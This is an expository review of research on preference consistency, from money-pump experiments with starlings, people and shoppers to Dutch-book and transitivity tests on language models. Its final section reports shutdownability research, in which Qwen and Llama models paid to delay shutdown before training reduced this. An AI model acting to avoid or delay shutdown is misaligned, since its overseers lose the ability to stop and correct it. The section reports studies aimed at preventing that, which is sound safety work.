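The starlings had learned the odds. When they could choose between the signals themselves, they preferred the signal for certain food to the uncertain signals more than 80% of the time, and almost always avoided the signal for no food. They had also experienced each option many times in trials that offered only that option. Yet their preference for the informative option grew stronger over the sessions, so repeated losses within a bird's lifetime did not correct it.

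Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the preference as a product of selection in the wild, where a predator can give up a chase once it knows the prey will escape. Suppose a full chase takes ten seconds. If the predator learns the outcome immediately, it spends ten seconds chasing for each animal it catches, however many escape. If it has to finish every chase and half of them fail, it spends twenty. If this explanation is right, the birds' preference should disappear when the signal comes just before the food would arrive, and it did.

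But this calculation leaves out the time spent searching for prey. If it takes 20 seconds to find each animal, a predator that catches one in five needs 110 seconds per catch, even if it abandons every hopeless chase at once, while a predator that catches half and finishes every chase needs only 60. The preference is therefore an advantage in the wild only if searching is quick or the two success rates are closer than they were in the experiment.

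A preference for early information can be consistent, since the timing of the information can count as part of the outcome. But information doesn't feed a starling's chicks, so selection could still act against the preference if birds often met such choices in the wild.

### Pumping money from people

In 1968 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein described an inconsistency in people that a trader could exploit. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $8 and another a 10% chance of $80. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot, say $9 compared with $7, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal. A trader can sell such a person the long shot for $9, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $7. The person ends up with neither bet and $2 less.

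The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments to discredit this result, but in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) they wrote that the data, taken at face value, are "simply inconsistent with preference theory". Some reversals may be mistakes, however. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz re-examined earlier experiments and found that when the payments gave people a reason to state their true valuations, stable preferences with random errors explained the results well.

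Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, tested whether losing money would stop people from reversing their preferences. Whenever a subject's prices contradicted their choices, the subject had to make a cycle of trades that lost money. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, review this and later experiments. When people repeated the same tasks, they "quickly" learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they also avoided reversals in new pairs of bets.

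The lesson also carried over to questions where no money was at stake. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001), in *Rationality spillovers*, studied people who had been through a money pump and then answered hypothetical questions about bets on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. They made fewer reversals, mainly because they now put lower prices on the long shots. Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that explaining money pumps with made-up examples had a similar effect, without subjects losing any money. Subjects also tended to put lower prices on other unlikely prizes afterwards, outside the tasks that produce reversals. They may therefore have learned to be wary of long shots rather than to be consistent in general. That would protect them from this money pump, but not necessarily from others.

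All of this is learning within a lifetime. The experimenters didn't remove the people who lost money, and those people changed their answers within a session.

### Markets without a money pump

Loomes and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about ordinary markets from the lesson. People rarely lose money to a transparent money pump outside confidence tricks, and they probably avoid such tricks by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than by having consistent preferences.

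People can also make many errors in ordinary trading without losing money. Suppose a bet is worth $4 to you, and you bid $5 for it in an auction. If the price is $6, you don't buy it and lose nothing. If the price is $3, you buy it and gain. Your mistake costs you money only if the price falls between $4 and $5, so most rounds give you no reason to correct it.

Even so, reversals can fade in auctions without a money pump. In a 1996 experiment by James Cox and David Grether, subjects repeatedly sold bets in an auction where the person asking the least sold at the second-lowest asking price. After five rounds, their prices generally agreed with their choices. But Loomes and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure what a bet is worth may move their asking price towards the last market price, which in this kind of auction is usually below what most sellers asked. Long shots have the widest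 range of plausible values, so their prices can fall furthest. This makes reversals less common even if nobody has become more consistent.

Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets designed to control for this effect. The gap between what people would pay for a bet and what they would accept to sell it shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not decline.

A field experiment with children gives more encouraging but weaker evidence of learning. In *The Market*, List and Millimet (2004) recruited children aged 6 to 18 at a shopping mall that was hosting a sports-card show. Each child received eleven sheets of different combinations of juice boxes and bags of chips, and picked one combination from each sheet. The experiment tested whether a utility function could fit each child's choices. A child fails if, for example, they pick combination A from a sheet that offers more than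 combination B, and pick B from a sheet that offers more than A. Of the children who took part in the card market, 66% passed, compared with 34% of the others.

More consistent children might be more likely to trade cards. List and Millimet therefore gave about $25 worth of cards to some of the other children, chosen by the hour of their visit. Seven months later, the children who had traded the cards they were given averaged 2.85 violations. Children who got no cards and stayed out of the market averaged 3.78, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance. Children who became regular traders improved more, though nobody had assigned them to trade regularly. Only 104 of the 277 original participants came back for the second test.

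List and Millimet also set up markets in which all the buyers were children who had made inconsistent choices. After a few rounds, prices were close to what standard theory predicts. But the sellers took more of the gains from trade than they did when the buyers were experienced and consistent. This suggests that inconsistent buyers can gain less from trade even when nobody uses a money pump against them, although inexperience at bargaining could also explain the difference.

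### What a trader could take from shoppers

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) estimates how much money people could lose through inconsistent choices in ordinary life. It uses two years of food purchases by 494 American households and compares what each household bought at different prices.

| | Coffee | Cereal | Household buys | Cost | Cost of the other month's basket |
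|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | $2 | $1 | 6 coffees, 2 cereals | $14 | $10 |
| Second month | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 6 cereals | $14 | $10 |

In each month the household could have bought the other month's basket for $4 less. No stable ranking that favours having more food explains both choices. A trader who could buy each basket in the month when it cost $10, and sell it to the household in the month when it cost $14, would make $8. That is 29% of the $28 the household spent. For any two baskets x and x′, bought at prices p and p′, the trader's profit is

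p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x).

About 80% of the households violated the test at least once. But the typical violation was worth only about 6% of the spending involved, or $12.80 for an average month's food bill of $213. The median household had only two inconsistent pairs of months out of a possible 325. A trader who exploited both would make about $50 over the two years, less than 1% of what the household spent on food.

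Even this may be an overestimate. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but some shoppers paid less because they had coupons. When they allowed for price errors of that size, none of the violations was large enough to reject the hypothesis that the household was consistent. Their statistical test is biased towards finding consistency, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, it rejected consistency in only about 5% of the cases.

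On the other hand, passing the test doesn't show much. When the researchers simulated households that divided their spending at random, only three or four of the 494 failed. The test also checks only whether some utility function fits purchases made at known prices, so it doesn't cover independence, which concerns choices between lotteries.

The trader in these calculations is imaginary, so the study provides no direct evidence of learning or selection. It does show that a real trader could extract only small sums, at least from grocery shoppers. In *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) defend such sums as a useful measure of how far a consumer departs from utility maximisation.

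If some people were more consistent than others in everything they did, competition in one part of life could spread consistency to the rest. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for such a trait in 1,055 Chinese supermarket customers. Each customer made 22 decisions about dividing tokens between two accounts, knowing that a random draw would determine which account paid out. The researchers compared these decisions with each customer's meat and vegetable purchases over two years.

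The average customer's choices were almost equally consistent in both settings. In each case, assuming that about 5% of spending was wasted would remove all the contradictions. But customers who were more consistent in the experiment were no more consistent than others in the shop. Chen and colleagues randomly reshuffled each person's spending shares across the rounds or months to see how consistent the choices would look by chance. By this standard, 77% of the customers were approximate utility maximisers in the experiment, but only 23% were in the shop.

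Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that links consistency in experiments to greater wealth. This could mean that consistent people gain an advantage over others, which is closer to selection between agents than anything in the money-pump experiments. But education or general ability might make people both richer and more consistent. And if consistency in an experiment doesn't carry over to supermarket shopping, rewarding it in one setting may do little to increase it in other settings.

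## Tests on language models

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can answer thousands of questions without remembering its earlier answers. Researchers can therefore check its choices for consistency far more thoroughly than they can check a shopper's. They have looked for cycles in models' preferences and for Dutch books in their forecasts, and a few have tried to train models to be more or less consistent.

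### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The outcomes came from a list of 500 that included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and the models had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

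They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a standard tool in psychology for turning noisy comparisons into a scale. It assumes that the utility of an outcome x varies randomly from one comparison to the next, with an average of μₓ and a variance of σₓ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. When the fitted numbers predict a language model's choices well, those choices look like a single ranking with some noise. The fit was better for larger models.

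To test transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability that a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. Random answers would form a cycle 25% of the time. In the largest models, the probability was below 1%.

Part of this fall may come from more decisive answers rather than better rankings. Suppose a model has a consistent ranking of three outcomes and follows it with probability p in each comparison. It will produce a cycle with probability p(1 − p). Without any change in the ranking, this probability falls from 24% when p is 0.6 to 9% when p is 0.9 and about 1% when p is 0.99.

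Mazeika and colleagues used a model's average confidence in its choices across many pairs as a proxy for completeness, and found that more capable models were more confident. But this proxy also measures decisiveness. Completeness allows indifference, so a model that chose "A" half the time on every pair could still satisfy it. The models also had to answer "A" or "B", so they had no way to leave a pair unranked. Detecting a preferential gap would take Thornley's test, which slightly improves one option and checks whether the model then prefers it.

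A language model's definite answer to a question about preferences is weak evidence of an underlying ranking. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models read a description of preferences that left two bundles of goods unranked. They almost never replied that they couldn't decide, although they answered correctly when the description did rank the bundles.

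Larger models interpret the questions better and have learned more about what people usually prefer. Either could make their answers more consistent without anyone having traded against them, so the trend with scale also does not show that exploitation made them consistent.

### Improving one option step by step

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers a slightly improved version of A to B, as it should. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable. They discarded the sets whose order was doubtful, which left 100.

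Each model compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. For each ladder and comparison statement, this gives a curve of seven numbers showing how often the model chose each version. The curve passes if it never falls as the version improves. It would fail if, for example, the model chose the fourth version 10 times out of 20 and the fifth only 9 times. The table shows the share of curves that passed for six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with reasoning (working through the question before answering) and without it.

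| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, so the failures don't come from misunderstanding the ladders.

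Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. The smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning did better than the full-sized one without it, and the middle-sized model beat the full-sized one either way. But developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, so size is not the only difference between them. The evidence for reasoning also comes mostly from the GPT-5.4 family. Reasoning helped two of the other models only slightly and made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse.

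The pass rate has a weakness too, because a flat curve passes. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but only 58% of its curves showed a statistically significant rise, the lowest share of any model. Turning reasoning on also reduced that share in all three GPT-5.4 models. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from models responding less to the improvements, rather than more consistently. A flat curve can still be sensible if even the worst version of a statement is better than the alternative.

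A preferential gap could also make a curve go up and down, since the model would choose arbitrarily. But here the models usually chose the same statement in nearly all 20 trials. A model that reliably chooses B over the improved A, the improved A over the original A, and the original A over B makes cyclic choices.

### One ranking or several

A company board can have circular preferences even when each member ranks the options consistently. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) suggest that language models have inconsistent preferences for the same reason, since they learn from text written by millions of people with different values.

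Seven models made four kinds of comparison: which of two jokes is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. If a model's answers came from a single noisy ranking, then whenever it chose A over B and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In nearly every case, the models violated this condition more than chance would explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

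This test assumes the noise is the same for every item. Mazeika and colleagues' model lets it vary, so A might beat B almost every time but beat a much noisier C only two times in three, without any cycle. Failing the test therefore doesn't rule out their model, but a stable cycle like the one in GPT-OSS 20B's choices does count against it.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of rankings, in which each answer comes from one ranking drawn at random. The mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. In the car dilemmas, it took only one ranking to fit Gemma 4 31B's answers, almost five to fit DeepSeek-R1 14B's, and between two and three to fit people's.

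A model with several rankings can lose money even if each ranking is consistent. Suppose one ranking puts A above B, another puts B above A, and each governs half the model's choices. If a trader keeps offering to swap whichever item the model holds for the other, charging a cent per swap, the model will accept about half the offers for as long as they continue.

Models are much more consistent when they only have to compare numbers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, and they avoided investments that had both a lower return and a higher risk. But changing an option's place in the list could change the value a model assigned to it, and adding a clearly worse third investment could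 change the strength of the model's preference between the other two. These effects changed the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent between the options.

Buchanan and Foster measure completeness as the probability that a model answers with one of the labels on the menu. This tests whether the model follows instructions, so it can't reveal a preferential gap either.

Results also depend on the subject. In Ajayi and colleagues' experiment, the models without reasoning passed 68% of the time on statements about saving lives and species, but only 38% on statements about personal freedom. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's deployment context changes how it ranks countries. A utility function fitted in one setting may therefore predict little about a model's preferences in another.

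### Stated preferences and effort

In all these studies, models choose between descriptions and never receive what they choose. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether utilities fitted to a model's choices also predict what it will work for. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices.

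The models then did four writing tasks, such as essays and translations, after being told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. The models had ranked some of these outcomes highly and others low. A panel of other language models compared the work without knowing which outcome each piece was for. Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

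Urging the models to try hard improved their results in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they were capable of better work. They also tended to do worse work when success would fund something harmful, so the promised consequences had some effect. But differences in fitted utility had no detectable effect on quality. A model can therefore answer questions about outcomes as an expected-utility maximiser would, yet not act like one when it could bring those outcomes about.

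### The largest guaranteed profit

Forecasts are easier to test because the laws of probability specify how they should relate to one another. De Finetti's theorem establishes when a bookmaker can profit from incoherent forecasts, and Andrews and Sarkar calculate the size of that profit.

Let c₁, …, cₙ be a model's forecasts for n events, and let b₁, …, bₙ be a trader's stakes, positive for tickets bought from the model and negative for tickets sold to it. As before, w lists which events happen in a given world. The trader looks for the stakes that give the largest v such that

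b₁(w₁ − c₁) + … + bₙ(wₙ − cₙ) ≥ v in every world, with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

The second condition limits the total stake to $1, since otherwise the trader could increase any profit by betting more. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve exactly. The answer is zero if the forecasts are coherent.

In one example, a model forecast a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of 26.11 cents, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 27.22 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the trader keeps 1.11 cents.

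That profit also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. Raising each of the two lower forecasts by 0.0111 and lowering the highest by the same amount would make them coherent, but changing all three by less would not.

Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers from 15 models. In the main comparison, each model answered 14 questions about the next day's return for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, with every question in a separate conversation. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

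Accuracy varied much less, with every model's average squared error between 0.197 and 0.216. But the more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Training that rewards accuracy might therefore also improve coherence. However, the correlation could also arise because some models are better at working with numbers, and it comes from comparing different models rather than following one through training.

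The experimenters also varied their questions to GPT-OSS-120B. Irrelevant remarks, even "I had coffee this morning, by the way", made its forecasts less coherent. Incoherence increased most, by up to about tenfold, when a note expressed optimism or when the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but guessed 70%. Random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions.

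Adding questions that linked two stocks increased the guaranteed profit by about a quarter of a cent per dollar. This supports the worry that agents facing more varied choices have more ways to be inconsistent. But asking all 14 questions about a single stock at once reduced the profit almost to zero. The model could make its answers consistent when it saw the questions together, but it could not coordinate them across separate conversations.

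Nobody can trade with the models at these prices, so the profits measure incoherence rather than real losses. A model that had to bet might answer differently.

### Learning from new evidence

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested how models revise their beliefs. They looked for Dutch books in the models' forecasts of real events, within one conversation and across several. They also had models play Twenty Questions and identify invented classes of protein from experimental results. They knew the correct probabilities in the protein task, so they could compare the models' answers with them.

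Models that answered without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Recent reasoning models gave exactly the right probabilities in the simpler protein worlds and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could also write and run code, they came close to the right answer even in worlds where no exact formula exists. These results make it less likely that incoherence is a fixed property of language models. A model may update coherently only when it has the time and tools to do the necessary computation.

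A predictor that updates incoherently is open to a Dutch book over time. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, derived a limit on the damage. Their analysis covers any system that makes predictions and revises them. Let D be the largest difference, over all events, between the probability a predictor gives now and the average probability it expects to give after its next update. In their betting set-up, which doesn't let the predictor owe more than it has, the largest sure loss is

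D / (1 + D)

of its initial wealth. For example, if it gives rain a probability of 0.6 but expects to give 0.5 on average after the update, D is 0.1 and it can lose about 9% of its wealth.

An incoherent predictor may also choose its data badly. Several formulas for identifying the most informative observation are equivalent for a coherent predictor. Reason and colleagues found that, for every approximate model they studied, these formulas often led to different choices. But the harm from a poor choice depended mainly on the model's accuracy. If training rewards good decisions, improving accuracy may therefore help more than removing incoherence.

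### When training rewards incoherence

Like selection, training favours changes that improve a score, but it adjusts one model instead of choosing among many. Most language models first learn to predict text. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves that a model that predicts text perfectly can still give incoherent answers.

Suppose half of the training texts come from authors who assert a claim and half from authors who deny it. Those who assert it write formally 60% of the time and casually 40% of the time, and those who deny it do the reverse. A model that predicts the texts as well as possible will give the claim a probability of 0.6 in a formal context and 0.4 in a casual one. Consider a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. A trader can buy it from the model for 40 cents using casual language, sell it back for 60 cents using formal language, and keep 20 cents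 whether or not the claim is true.

More data won't remove this difference, because both numbers correctly predict what each author will write. Dragonevskiy grants that treating style as evidence about the author is not irrational. It becomes a problem when a user asks a question, because the user's style is not evidence about whether the claim is true. Training selects against coherence in this case, because a model that gave 0.5 in both contexts would predict the texts less well, even though the trader could not exploit it.

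Dragonevskiy looked for the same pattern in three sizes of a real model, Qwen2.5, by asking questions in two formats. The average guaranteed profit was 15 cents per dollar for the smallest, 2 cents for the middle one and 6 cents for the largest, so incoherence didn't fall steadily with size.

### Training against a bookmaker

Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the Dutch-book profit as a training signal. A developer could reward a model for making a group of related forecasts coherent instead of scoring each forecast separately, and wouldn't need to know the outcomes.

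Dragonevskiy tried a version of this with the smallest Qwen2.5 model. One group of runs trained the model only to answer factual questions correctly. Another added a penalty equal to the profit a bookmaker could make from its answers, and an accuracy term that pulled its probabilities towards the truth where it was known. The profits below are in cents per dollar staked.

| | Before training | Facts only | With penalty and accuracy term |
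|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from a statement and its negation (median) | 23.7 | 28.2 | 0.15 |
| Profit from one question in two formats (mean) | 9.7 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

The middle column is relevant to selection because few other studies compare the same model before and after training. Training on facts greatly improved accuracy but did not reduce either kind of profit. It also made the model's answers about chains of comparisons, such as which of three mountains is highest, roughly five times as exploitable. The experiment used a small model and a narrow set of facts, but it shows that a training process can reward good performance without making a model more coherent.

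The right-hand column shows that exploitation can make a model coherent if the losses count towards its score. In another experiment, a second program had to learn which sets of bets guaranteed a profit. The share of its budget that it put on genuine opportunities rose from about half to 75%. The language model became about as coherent as it had with the fixed penalty. This is close to the process Omohundro described, in which rivals find an agent's inconsistencies and the agent changes in response.

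In an earlier set of four runs that added only the coherence penalty to the factual training, without the accuracy term, two runs failed. In some failures the model gave everything a probability of 0.5, while in others it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts. A bookmaker cannot profit from either pattern. Adding the accuracy term fixed most of this, though on its own the term did not reduce the profit from asking a question in two formats.

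The method was less reliable on the largest of the three models, which lost its factual accuracy in one run in four. Dragonevskiy also found that the largest model was almost completely confident in most of its answers before this training. A low Dutch-book profit may therefore partly reflect overconfidence.

### Training agents to leave options unranked

Training can also create preferential gaps, such as those meant to keep agents from resisting shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving agents preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent will never give up anything it values to make an earlier or later shutdown more likely.

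Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train this pattern. Simple agents moved around a small grid collecting coins, and could press a button to delay the end of the run. The reward for a coin of value c was

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current run, a is how many earlier runs in the series had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length.

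Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the first run was short. If the agent collects all it can in the second run, it earns 0.95 for another short run and 1.05 for a long one. It therefore does better by varying the length, but it can't alternate because it can't remember its earlier choices. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible. The agents learned a policy close to this one.

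The agents count as lacking a preference between run lengths if they choose between them at random, which by itself could also indicate indifference. But they reliably prefer more valuable coins within a run of a given length. Because the reward is divided by m, making the coins in the longer run more valuable gives them no reason to choose that run more often. By Thornley's test, this pattern is a preferential gap.

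The gap exists only if we treat each run as a separate outcome. The reward adds up over the whole series, so an agent that follows the best policy also maximises expected utility over series of runs. As with Barrington's rule-following agents, whether the agent counts as a maximiser depends on how we describe the outcomes.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models, and tested them in situations they had not seen in training. On new grids, the networks collected a larger share of the coins available for their chosen length than networks trained in the ordinary way, by 11% with one training algorithm and 18% with another. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the networks from memorising the training grids. At least in this setting, gaps did not make the agents worse at collecting coins for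 a given length.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for the language models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. One test offered them short and long runs, and another let them pay to make a later shutdown more likely.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the long run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |

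In the second test, giving up points raised the expected score overall but lowered it for any given run length. Suppose a short run scores 2, a long run scores 10, and they are equally likely. Giving up 1 point to raise the chance of a long run to 90% would increase the expected score from 6 to 8.2, but runs of either length would score 1 point less. An ordinary score-maximiser would make this trade, but an agent with the preferences Thornley proposes would not.

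The training had not included choices like this, so the fall in payments suggests that the models learned something more general than how to randomise. They didn't always learn what the researchers intended. Llama became reluctant to delay shutdown even when it would lose nothing by doing so or would improve its score for every length.

These gaps came from a reward designed to produce them. Before that training, Qwen almost always chose the longer run, and the grid agents trained only to collect coins also settled on one length. The experiments end once the gaps appear, so they don't show whether further training on ordinary tasks, or repeated losses to a trader, would remove them.
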